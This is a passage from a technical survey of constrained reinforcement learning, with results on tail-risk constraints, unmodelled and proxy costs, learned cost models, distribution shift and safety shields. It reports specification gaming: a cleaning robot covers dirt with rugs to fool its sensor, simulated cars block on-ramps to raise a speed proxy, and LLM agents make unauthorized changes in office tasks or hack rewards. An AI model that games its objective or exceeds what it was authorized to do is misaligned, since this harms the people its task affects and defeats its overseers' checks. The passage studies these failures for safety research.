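The statistical argument for Canary is stronger. In a batch of 100 episodes, an estimate of CVaR for the worst 2% uses only the two most costly, while the mean and variance use all 100. As ε shrinks, the relative noise in a CVaR estimate grows without limit, but the relative noise in Canary's estimate stays bounded if most episodes have some cost. If cost appears only in rare disasters, as with the erratic policy, most episodes in the batch have zero cost and Canary loses this advantage.

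The tests used 30 training runs per method and allowed at most 2% of episodes to exceed the cost limit. EcoAnt is a walking robot with a limited battery, PointGoal is a navigation task, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy squares. CPO directly constrained the probability of exceeding the limit by assigning a cost of 1 to each episode that did so. CVaR-CPO constrained CVaR using a critic that predicts a distribution of costs. The table covers the second half of training.

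| Task | Method | Episodes over the cost limit | Runs that kept to 2% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
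| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

CVaR-CPO failed the 2% requirement on EcoAnt in all 30 runs. Its CVaR constraint is stricter than that requirement, so a policy that met the constraint would have passed. Presumably the algorithm could not estimate or enforce the constraint well enough.

Canary was the most reliable method overall, although it only tied with CVaR-CPO on PointGoal. It also gave up a lot of reward. A standard algorithm with no constraint earned 1,321 on EcoAnt and 69 on PointGoal, but exceeded the limit in more than half of its episodes. Canary earned about 6% as much on each task.

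Canary never satisfied its constraint on EcoAnt or PointGoal, because the left side of the inequality stayed above ℓ in every run. The policies still met the 2% requirement in most runs because Cantelli's inequality allows for far worse distributions than the ones that occurred. An engineer could reasonably rely on this margin, but it came from the cost distributions in these tasks, and another task with the same mean and variance could have a worse tail.

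### Penalizing uncertain cost predictions

Another approach, *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026), addresses a lack of data about danger by training five cost critics on different random selections of the same data. If their predictions for an action differ, the data probably contain little information about it, and the policy receives a penalty for choosing it, proportional to the standard deviation of the five predictions. The penalty's scaling factor is derived from Louis Bachelier's option-pricing formula of 1900.

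BCPPO does not bound CVaR or any other tail measure. Hou and colleagues state that disagreement among its critics is not the probability of a disaster, does not limit the prediction error, and provides no safety guarantee. The critics could all agree and still be wrong. The penalty on disagreement also works only while the separate weight on mean cost is above zero. At the default settings, one unit of disagreement adds only about 0.002 to an action's estimated cost advantage.

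The comparison covered seven methods in 175 training runs across five tasks. No other method achieved both a higher mean reward and a lower mean CVaR than BCPPO on any task. This is a modest claim, because it would hold for any method with the lowest CVaR, however little reward it earned. Push1 was the only task on which BCPPO matched or beat every competitor on both measures.

The costs in these runs were artificial as well. Each step had a small cost for large actions, plus a spike whenever values in the robot's observation became large. This design deliberately creates a tail of high-cost episodes, which is useful for a stress test, but the cost does not correspond to entering a hazard.

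### A network-security study where the average did better

Focusing on the worst episodes does not always reduce catastrophes. In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) trained five agents to defend a simulated company network against an intruder. Restoring an infected machine removes the intruder but takes the machine offline, so each episode had a budget of 50 restorations. Smaller budgets covered firewall changes and restorations made without visible evidence of an attack. An episode counted as catastrophic if the average alert level passed a threshold meant to indicate that many machines were compromised.

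One method that gave weight only to the worst tenth of episodes in each training batch had catastrophes in 9% of episodes, compared with 1.5% for a similar method without the reweighting. A graph-based method without constraints had catastrophes in 3.5% of episodes. With Lagrangian constraints on the expected number of restorations and other costly actions, it had none in 600 episodes. There were also none in another 600 episodes from two longer training runs, compared with a rate of 6.3% for the unconstrained version.

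This result is a reason not to assume that a method is safer because it uses CVaR. But the reweighting was based on low *rewards*, so the study did not test a constraint on the CVaR of cost. The 9% also comes from a single training run of 100 episodes, so the worst tenth is about ten episodes. Silva suggests that this was too little experience for the reweighting to work.

The expected-cost constraint also cannot fully explain why the constrained agents had no catastrophic episodes, because a hard rule blocked their costly actions once the relevant budget was used up. They made about 16 restorations per episode instead of 355, and their average reward was lower than that of agents that did nothing. The idle agents also had no catastrophic episodes in 140 attempts. The constraint may therefore have prevented catastrophes mainly by making the agents passive, or the alert level may be a poor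 measure of catastrophe.

### What a limit on CVaR still permits

CVaR is itself an average, over the worst episodes instead of all of them. At α = 0.1, ten episodes in 100 that cost 25 each produce the same CVaR as one that costs 250 and nine that cost nothing. If costs are never negative and CVaR_α is at most d, then for any cost K above d:

**P(C ≥ K) ≤ αd/K**

This limit is α times the one that Markov's inequality gives for a budget on the mean. With d = 25 and α = 0.1, the warehouse robot could still spend one whole episode in 400 in a danger zone, compared with one in 40 under the ordinary budget. If it runs a few dozen episodes a day, that could happen every couple of weeks. To lower the limit to one in a million, a designer would have to set α to 0.00004 and constrain the worst one in 25,000 episodes.

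A smaller α also makes CVaR harder to measure. Even at α = 0.1, a test of 100 episodes has about an 8% chance of containing none of the erratic policy's bad episodes. Its estimated CVaR would then be 0 instead of 250, and the policy would count as tail-safe. At α = 0.00004, collecting ten tail episodes to average, as in the navigation tests, would require 250,000 episodes, which would take one robot almost five years at ten minutes per episode.

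## What happens to harms that the cost function leaves out?

The mean, CVaR and chance constraints summarize an episode's cost in different ways, but they all use the same cost function. If that function counts only the time the robot spends in danger zones, constraining even the worst one in 25,000 episodes limits only that time.

Suppose an unconstrained warehouse robot delivers 20 boxes per episode, all through the picking aisle, and spends 5 steps in the danger zone on each trip, for a cost of 100. The designer then trains it to a budget of 25. The robot learns to take 5 boxes through the aisle and the other 15 along a narrow corridor, where it spends 12 steps per trip turning in front of a fire exit. Its cost is now 25, so it satisfies the constraint, but it blocks the fire exit for 180 of its 1,000 steps, which it never did before.

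Let U be the unmodelled cost, which is 1 for each step in front of the exit and 0 otherwise. CPO never uses U, so it would train the same policy even if the door were not a fire exit. A bound on the danger-zone cost C therefore limits U only if the two costs are related. For example, if U is never more than k times C at any step, then J_U is at most k times J_C, and the budget limits both. A budget for danger zones would therefore also limit injuries that happen only there. But in the fire-exit example, the robot blocks the exit because that route keeps C low.

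### How far an unmodelled cost can drift

Achiam and colleagues prove Corollary 2 for any cost function, and the proof does not require the algorithm to know about it. It therefore applies to U:

**J_U(π′) − J_U(π) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A_U(s, a) ] + 2γ ε_U / (1 − γ)² × E[ TV(s) ]**

Here the states come from the old policy and the actions from the new one. A_U and ε_U are defined like the cost advantage and ε_C, but with U in place of the cost.

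For C, the budget controls the first term. Nobody computes that term for U, but the trust region still limits it. The old policy's advantages average to zero in every state, so only the change in action probabilities matters. The expected advantage in a state is then at most 2 × TV(s) × A_max, where A_max is the largest absolute value of A_U. Since the average TV is at most √(δ/2), one update satisfies:

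J_U(π_{k+1}) ≤ J_U(π_k) + √(2δ) × [ A_max/(1 − γ) + γ ε_U/(1 − γ)² ]

At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the added amount is 14 × A_max + 1,400 × ε_U, which is slightly looser than the slack for C. But the limit for C is measured from the budget d at every update, while the limit for U is measured from its value after the previous update.

If U rises by 0.05 at each of 1,000 updates, the total rise is 50. At γ = 0.99, U cannot exceed 100, so the robot would spend at least half of its discounted time in front of the exit. Even an engineer who logged U could not tell a rise of 0.05 from noise. If the discounted U of single episodes had a standard deviation of 10, the average of 30 episodes would have a standard error of 1.8. To detect the rise, the engineer would have to compare the current policy with a much older one.

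The 0.05 is only an illustration, and U need not rise. If each update moved U up or down by 0.05 at random, the typical change after 1,000 updates would be about 1.6. A steady rise needs a cause, such as a route that keeps earning reward or competition for resources. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) summarizes a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, where resources are limited, optimizing some features of the world can, in plausible settings, be arbitrarily bad for features that the objective leaves out. In a warehouse, the robot and the people who may need the exit compete for limited floor space.

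### Harms nobody listed

*ClashBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents interfere with other work on the same machine, cites a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues on how pursuing a harmless objective can cause side effects. A designer who doesn't think of a side effect will not give it a cost.

A controlled way to study this is to delete a known harm from the objective and train again. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) describes such a test in simulated drug trials, where an agent chooses doses for patients to find the highest dose they can tolerate. The normal objective includes a small penalty for toxic reactions. The researchers removed this penalty and kept the main simulation and evaluation the same.

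| Measure | With penalty | Without penalty (two settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that select the correct dose | 56% | 60–61% |
| Trials that stop when they should not | 3.5% | 0.4–0.8% |
| Mean number of toxic reactions | 6.5 | 9.1–9.8 |
| Unsafe-patient fraction | 18% | 32–36% |

The agent improved on both measures of success. Someone who had not thought of toxicity would have preferred the second version. The penalty was part of the reward, so this was not a constrained method, but leaving out a cost function removes the same information.

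Task success is a similarly poor guide to side effects in language-model agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, and checked every change against a list of what the user had authorized. An agent that replied to a customer about an outage, for example, might also comment on an internal ticket. Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The second figure falls to 4.1% without the deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which any action before a clarifying question counted as a violation and the goal automatically counted as met. DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%, although their success rates were almost the same.

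Deployed agents have also caused harms that their designers did not anticipate, but such incidents are not tests of constrained reinforcement learning.

### Proxies that come apart from the harm

A designer may include a harm in the cost function but measure something else that usually goes with it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true objective in the states and actions that a chosen base policy produces, such as a policy that imitates ordinary human behaviour. The correlation can fail in other states and actions, and training may lead the agent to them.

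One experiment used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true objective was to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy was average speed. In ordinary traffic, commuting time falls as average speed rises. But after training on the proxy, the self-driving cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, which raised the average speed, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

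The table shows the true reward, where higher is better, for this simulator and two others. The last column shows results with an added penalty for visiting states and taking actions that are unusual for the base policy.

| Task | Proxy | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Proxy plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Gives priority to the cost of insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
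| Pandemic policy | Omits political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |

In all three, training on the proxy did more harm than leaving the base policy unchanged. Those proxies were rewards. A cost proxy differs a little because the agent gains nothing by lowering the measured cost further once it is well within budget. But when the budget restricts the agent, it can earn more reward by finding situations where the measured cost is low, whether or not the actual harm is low too.

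### Sensors that fail to register the harm

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a robot in a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and a cheap sensor cannot tell a covered cell from a clean one. After the robot trained for 500 episodes on the sensor's count of clean cells, 23 cells looked clean, but two of those had dirt under rugs, and the bin was empty.

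If a cleaning robot's cost came from a sensor that added 1 for each cell that looked dirty, the robot could lower its cost by covering the dirt with rugs. A bound on expected cost would still be correct for the sensor's count, but that count would leave out the dirt under the rugs.

Osei then added a different cost, which was 1 for each use of a rug and 1 if the robot still held dirt at the end. The retrained robot used no rugs and put two of the four pieces of dirt in the bin. In this grid, the sensor's gain always equals the number of pieces delivered plus this cost, so a hard cap on the cost would guarantee a minimum amount of real cleaning for any given sensor gain. But the equation holds only because the cost covers every way to fool the sensor and the program detects rug use perfectly.

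Even here, the cost was not enough by itself. Half of each training batch came from 20 demonstrations of real cleaning. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and real cleaning fell back towards its original level. Osei also describes the final policy as free of both exploits, but reports a remaining cost of 1 with no rugs used, so the robot must have finished while still holding dirt. The experiment covers only one layout.

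### Learned cost models that err

When people can recognize a harm but cannot write a formula for it, designers may train a network to predict the cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) tested several such networks on robot tasks where the true cost was available for checking. The networks learned from comparisons of pairs of episodes and from "safe" or "unsafe" labels. Each cell in the table gives the trained policy's true cost, with its reward in brackets, both averaged over five runs.

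| Task | Budget | True cost used in training | PPO-BT | RLSF | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) | 18.5 (23.4) |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) | 34.9 (3.2) |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) | 37.5 (8.7) |

PPO-BT, which uses the cost-learning method from Safe RLHF, exceeded the true budget by 20% to 35% in all three tasks, although its policies had apparently settled within the learned constraint. Li and colleagues explain that a network trained on comparisons learns to rank episodes correctly but not how much worse the worst ones are. True costs have a long tail, because one collision often leads to more, but the network tends to learn a symmetrical distribution with a lower mean. Their own method, PbCRL, pushes the predicted cost of unsafe episodes further above the threshold. RLSF had the opposite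 problem, producing policies so cautious that they hardly performed the tasks. Learned costs do not explain all of the overshoot on Goal and Push, since policies trained on the true cost also went slightly over budget.

When Li and colleagues trained PbCRL's cost network only on data collected in advance, the true cost on Goal was 22.7, over the budget of 20. When they also updated the network with labels for episodes from the policy in training, the cost was 18.5. On Push, the cost fell from 37.5 to 34.9, which is within the variation between runs. The likely reason for the improvement is that a policy in training reaches situations unlike those in the original data.

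An algorithm can observe the true cost and still not change its behavior. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a cost budget of zero. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The cost model's training data contains no unsafe events, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The agent takes the unsafe action, the real cost is 1, and the algorithm raises the weight ν on cost. But the agent scores the unsafe action as 1 − ν × 0, which is 1 however large ν becomes, so it continues to prefer that action.

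Pessimistic cost estimates might help when the model was trained on too little data about a harm included in the objective, but they cannot help when the objective omits the harm. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends distinguishing these two errors so that designers do not mistake an incomplete objective for an inaccurate model, or the reverse.

### Adding more cost functions

Giving the fire exit its own cost and budget would bring it under Proposition 2. This approach can work very well for rules that someone has written down. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as reading a record before changing it. Agents rewarded only for the outcome broke these rules in nearly every episode. After adding a penalty for each violation, agents almost never broke the rules and still completed most tasks, with about as many actions as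 before.

Someone still has to think of each rule. *CRAX* (2026), a recent benchmark, uses five main kinds of constraint: hazards, speed, height, contact with the ground and staying inside a region. None would penalize a blocked fire exit. According to *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), operators often take safety constraints for granted and never specify them. Keeping fire exits clear seems like a rule they would leave out for this reason. Even a complete list can become outdated when conditions change, as Tomashevskiy (2026) notes in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*.

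The list of penalties may also have to grow during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a training method that adds penalties as the model develops new bad habits. In a counselling task, the method added the first one at step 5 of 200 and had to restore some penalties that it had dropped. Making existing penalties heavier does not remove the need to find the missing ones. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) multiplied the points that models lost for bad outcomes by up to 20. It found that this narrowed or slowed their search for loopholes but did not fundamentally change what they were optimizing.

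### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

A designer could try to learn unwritten rules from what experts do, such as an experienced driver's habit of keeping fire exits clear. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a standard procedure. The procedure alternates between training a policy to maximize a known reward under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint to separate the states this policy visits from those the experts visit. Over time, the constraint rules out states that would earn reward but that experts avoid.

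Learning constraints from expert demonstrations assumes that the designer knows the experts' reward, has a suitable family of possible constraints and chooses a sensible cost threshold. The demonstrations must also include situations where breaking the constraint would have earned the experts more reward. If their best route never passes the fire exit, the designer can't tell whether they would have kept the exit corridor clear.

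The learned constraint also depends on the machine. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that the constraint approximates the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the failures themselves. For a heavy robot that needs two metres to stop from full speed, this set includes states in which it is moving at full speed toward a shelf less than two metres away. With the same constraint, a robot with better brakes would be too cautious, and one with worse brakes could still crash. The paper suggests combining constraints learned on machines with different dynamics, but leaves this to future work.

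### Penalties for side effects

Instead of listing harms, a designer can penalize large changes of any kind. In attainable utility preservation, the designer chooses some auxiliary objectives, and the agent pays for actions that change how well it could pursue them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the method. With Q_i(s, a) for the value that the agent could attain on objective i after action a, and a₀ for doing nothing, the penalty is proportional to:

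the sum over i of | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀) |

Breaking a vase changes many such values for good, so the penalty is high even though nobody mentioned vases.

But these values measure only what the agent can achieve. A robot blocking a fire exit can still do almost everything it could do before, while the people behind it can no longer get out that way. The penalty would reflect this harm only if some auxiliary objective depended on people getting through the door, and choosing that objective amounts to listing the harm.

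Comparing the agent's actions with doing nothing also causes problems. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) notes that if the agent compares the current world with the world's starting state, it is penalized for changes other people made. Comparing the current world with one in which the agent had never acted avoids this but can cause other problems, such as penalizing the same action repeatedly. The paper therefore compares each action with inaction at that step, so not acting is never penalized. Under this rule, a robot parked in front of the exit would receive no penalty for staying there.

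Early tests of attainable utility preservation used tiny grids and many auxiliary objectives. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) later got good results with a single learned objective in SafeLife, a larger test environment for side effects. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still describes such measures as limited to fairly simple environments, partly because they require the agent to observe the state. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adds that the original method has no principled way to set the penalty's weight and no guarantee on how often violations occur.

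Penalties also reduce some useful behaviour, even when they target a specific harm. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do favours for one another that can damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for that damage reduced the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

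Another option is to limit how far the agent can move from a policy whose side effects people already accept. This addresses the accumulation problem because the reference policy stays fixed, while CPO's trust region moves with every update. The last column of the traffic table shows the results with this penalty, which prevented the damage and improved on the base policy in all three tasks.

The penalty has to compare the states the policies visit, because similar actions can lead to very different states over a long episode. In the insulin task, a penalty on action probabilities alone left the true reward at −74.8, slightly worse than the base policy's −72.6. The results also use the best penalty weight for each task, and a designer who cannot measure the true reward would have no direct way to identify that weight.

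Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. Their guarantee covers only policies that stay within what the reference policy does, because the true reward could be arbitrarily bad in situations the reference policy never reaches. If the trusted warehouse robot never used the corridor, the method provides no way to determine whether the corridor is safe, so the newly trained robot has to avoid it.

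### Human review

People can also watch the robot and label what they see. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) introduced RLSF, in which reviewers label segments of an episode as safe or unsafe. A segment is safe only if every step in it is. An unsafe label does not identify the bad step, so RLSF treats every step in that segment as possibly unsafe. It counts a step as costly if most of the segments that contain it are unsafe. With exact labels and enough data, this rule catches every unsafe step, but it also counts harmless steps as costly if they often occur near unsafe ones. This could explain why RLSF produced cautious behavior in the tests by Li and colleagues.

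RLSF's guarantee and PbCRL assume accurate feedback. Reviewers must be able to see the harm, recognize it and label it consistently. A reviewer who follows the warehouse robot through the whole building would probably object to the blocked exit at once, but one who watches only clips from the picking aisle would see just that the robot rarely enters the aisle.

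## Does the guarantee hold when the environment changes after training?

Even if the designer has thought of every harm, including the blocked fire exit, and measures each one correctly, CPO's theorem covers those costs only in the warehouse where the robot trained. If the operator reseals the floor or moves the robot to another building, the same network can have a very different expected cost. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between training and use.

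### What the theorem takes from the training environment

The starting distribution μ and the transition probabilities P can both change while the network stays the same. A new delivery schedule may leave pallets in the aisle at the start of more episodes, which changes μ. Worn brakes change P, because the robot takes longer to stop after the same command.

The theorem also assumes the state is known, but a real robot acts on sensor readings. If a camera slips by a few degrees, the network receives different inputs in the same situations and may choose different actions, even though its parameters haven't changed. The readings may also omit part of the state. If the robot can't sense how slippery the floor is, two floors that look identical to it can require different braking distances.

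The trust region does not help when the environment changes, because it compares the action probabilities of two networks given the same inputs. If the network stays the same, the KL divergence is zero no matter how much the warehouse changes.

In the toy warehouse, a policy update too large for CPO's trust region raised the robot's chance of entering the aisle from 10% to 20%, its chance of staying there from 50% to 75%, and its expected cost from 1.41 to 3.56. A slippery floor can have the same effect while the robot keeps its old policy. If one in nine attempts to stay on the open floor ends in the aisle, and half the attempts to leave the aisle fail, the robot again enters with probability 20% and stays with probability 75%, so its expected cost is again 3.56. CPO would have rejected the policy update, but it can't prevent the same increase in cost when the floor changes, because its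 trust region limits only changes to the policy.

### How much a change in the world can add

We can limit how much the change raises the expected discounted cost, using much the same derivation as for two policies. Let P be the old transition probabilities and P′ the new ones, and let η (eta) be the largest total variation distance between them for any state and action. The policy, starting distribution and cost function stay the same. Let V(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s onwards in the old environment. Costs are never negative, and c_max is the highest possible cost of one step.

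1. Run the policy in the new environment. At each step, take the cost of that step, plus γ times V of the next state, minus V of the current state.
2. In the old environment, this quantity would average to zero by the definition of V. In the new one, it averages to γ times the difference between the mean of V(next state) under P′ and its mean under P.
3. V lies between 0 and c_max/(1 − γ). Moving a share η of the probability from the best next state to the worst therefore changes the mean of V by at most η c_max/(1 − γ).
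4. Multiply the quantity at step t by γ^t and add up the whole episode. The V terms of later states cancel, which leaves the difference between the new expected cost J_C′ and the old one. The discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ).

The result is:

**|J_C′(π) − J_C(π)| ≤ γ η c_max / (1 − γ)²**

With γ = 0.99, η = 0.001 and c_max = 1, the limit is 9.9, while the largest possible discounted cost is 100. Once η reaches about 1%, the limit is also 100, so it no longer rules anything out.

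A simple fault can come close to this worst case. Suppose the robot never entered a danger zone in training. Then a wheel wears out, and at each step the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of swerving into a danger zone and jamming there until the episode ends. Its expected discounted cost rises from 0 to 9.0. It jams in 63% of 1,000-step episodes and spends an average of 368 steps per episode in danger. If the robot could free itself after ten steps on average, the same η would raise its discounted cost by only 0.9.

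In the worst case, this increase comes on top of CPO's slack:

J_C′(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)² + γ η c_max / (1 − γ)²

The designer chooses δ but not η, which is also hard to measure. To keep the last term below 1 at γ = 0.99, η must be below about 0.0001. By the rule of three, an engineer would need about 30,000 trials of one action in one state, all without a particular new outcome, to show that the outcome is that rare. The test would then have to be repeated for other states and actions. A change in μ could raise the expected cost by up to another 10 if a tenth of episodes now start in situations that never occurred in training.

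*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) states a related bound on the probability of a safety violation. If transition probabilities and costs vary smoothly with conditions, this probability rises at most in proportion to the size of the change in conditions. The paper only sketches the proof and gives no value for the constant of proportionality, so an engineer could not use the bound to calculate a risk.

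### Unseen patients in a diabetes simulator

Patients respond differently to insulin, so diabetes is a natural test of distribution shift. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a blood glucose simulator for type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one. Its virtual patients are ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults.

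Every five minutes, the agent receives 14 numbers, including a glucose reading, the insulin still active from earlier doses and the time since the last meal. It then recommends an insulin dose and an amount to eat. It cannot observe the patient's insulin sensitivity or how fast the patient absorbs food. The simulator also applies basic checks, such as blocking insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. The cost rises with dangerous glucose levels and penalizes low glucose more heavily than high, because low glucose is the more acute danger.

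The researchers trained eight algorithms with a cost limit of 100, using a separate policy for each combination of diabetes type and age group. Each policy trained on one virtual patient in one-day episodes. The tests lasted seven days and covered nine other patients in each group. The table shows the average time in range (the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL) and a clinical risk index, where lower is better.

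| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
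| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patient in range more than 80% of the time, with a risk index below 5. None of them met either standard on the unseen patients. For CPO, time outside the range grew from about 3 hours a day to 5.6.

PCPO is the exception, but only because it had already failed on the training patient. It kept that patient in range for less than half as long as CPO did, even though both methods have the same worst-case bound for a policy within its budget. The researchers tuned only the learning rates, so tuning other settings might have helped PCPO.

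The results do not directly test CPO's theorem. Kwon and colleagues report clinical measures instead of the expected cost that the algorithms constrained, so the table doesn't show how far any policy exceeded its limit of 100. They did check that the training cost and the risk index tend to rise and fall together, so the constrained cost probably increased too.

Training on a single patient is also a severe test. The researchers chose it to reflect how little data a real controller might have, but a developer with a simulator could train on many virtual patients. The expected cost would then be an average over patients as well as days, so the theorem would apply to a patient drawn at random from the same population, but it would not limit each patient's expected cost. One patient in ten could have an expected cost ten times the limit if the other nine had none.

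### A shield that checks each dose

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a component that checks the agent's proposed actions while it runs, without changing the policies. A neural network predicts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for each of the policy's most likely insulin doses, combined with every meal size. The network combines several learned patterns of glucose response and fits their weights to the patient's recent data. If the predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold, the shield makes that action less likely.

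The shield subtracts a penalty of 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of a flagged action's probability, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1, so the action remains possible. If the policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 90% and the shield flags nothing else, a penalty of 5 reduces the probability to about 6%. If the probability starts at 99.9%, it falls to 87% with a penalty of 5, or 4% with a penalty of 10. A formally verified shield would rule the dose out altogether, as long as its model of the patient was correct.

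The table gives the time in range with the shield, with the change from the unshielded policy in brackets, in percentage points.

| Algorithm | Type 1, pump | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 85.5% (+4.7) | 95.1% (+13.5) | 80.0% (+5.2) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.6% (+8.1) | 93.0% (+14.2) | 81.8% (+4.5) |
| RCPO | 86.5% (+6.9) | 84.3% (+12.7) | 80.3% (+0.9) |
| CRPO | 83.8% (+7.8) | 86.5% (+8.0) | 85.6% (+11.8) |
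| FOCOPS | 82.6% (+3.1) | 76.7% (+3.5) | 79.7% (+5.4) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.7% (+5.8) | 81.4% (+4.1) | 73.4% (+0.7) |
| CUP | 73.3% (−0.2) | 80.2% (+4.2) | 84.5% (+3.7) |
| PCPO | 35.1% (−0.1) | 43.6% (+2.0) | 45.1% (+2.9) |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 13–14% for strong methods such as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, but those figures come from type 2 diabetes with a pump. Averaged over the three types, CPO gained about 8 points and PPO-Lagrangian about 9, still a large improvement for a component that requires no retraining. Without a pump, three of the Lagrangian-style methods gained some time in range, but their patients' glucose fluctuated more.

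The shield could do little for PCPO, because it only adjusts the probabilities that the policy supplies. A simpler shield with fixed glucose thresholds sometimes did better for poor policies like PCPO's, but it often made good ones worse. It forced a large insulin dose when glucose was high, which made glucose fall too far, and the rescue meal then sent it back up.

The shield's own theorem assumes that, with probability at least 1 − α, the network never overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL over the next two hours. Under that assumption, an action that passes the 80 mg/dL check keeps glucose at or above 70 mg/dL for those two hours with probability at least 1 − α. The theorem doesn't give a value for α, so an engineer would have to measure it, and a value from one group of patients might not apply to another. In tests, the network's root-mean-square error was 4.4 mg/dL, but we can't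 tell from this how often it overestimates by more than 10 mg/dL.

The theorem also covers only actions that pass the check, but the shield sometimes allows actions that fail it. The researchers switched off the prediction check between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small errors there caused too many unnecessary corrections. The network also learned from the same simulator that produced the test patients. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate its forecasts. Such a shield therefore doesn't require the environment to stay the same, but it does assume that the network can still predict it.

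### Agents that keep learning

A robot could instead continue training after its environment changes. Proposition 2 applies in the new environment once CPO has collected a batch there, if the update problem has a solution. But the robot has to run its old policy to collect that batch. If the old policy is far over budget there, CPO must use recovery steps, which the proposition does not cover.

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested this on three tasks that change over time. Two involve walking robots with a speed limit, a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged ant. Every million steps, the simulator removes or restores some of their legs. In the third, a robot arm cycles through closing a faucet, pushing a button and closing a drawer, with a coffee mug in its way. The cost is the mug's tilt in degrees.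 The arm switches jobs every two million steps, but the rule about the mug stays the same.

The table shows results for four of the eight methods, averaged over five training runs. PPO has no constraint, and CPPO-PID is a Lagrangian method with a more refined rule for adjusting the weight on cost. Forgetting is roughly the share of its earlier improvement on a task that an agent has lost when the task returns.

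| Task | Method | Reward or success rate | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| Cheetah | CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| Cheetah | CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 |
| Cheetah | Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |
| Ant | PPO | 3,282 | 0.02 | 9,181 |
| Ant | CPO | 2,709 | 0.30 | 886 |
| Ant | CPPO-PID | 2,689 | 0.01 | 801 |
| Ant | Safe EWC | 2,690 | 0.05 | 312 |
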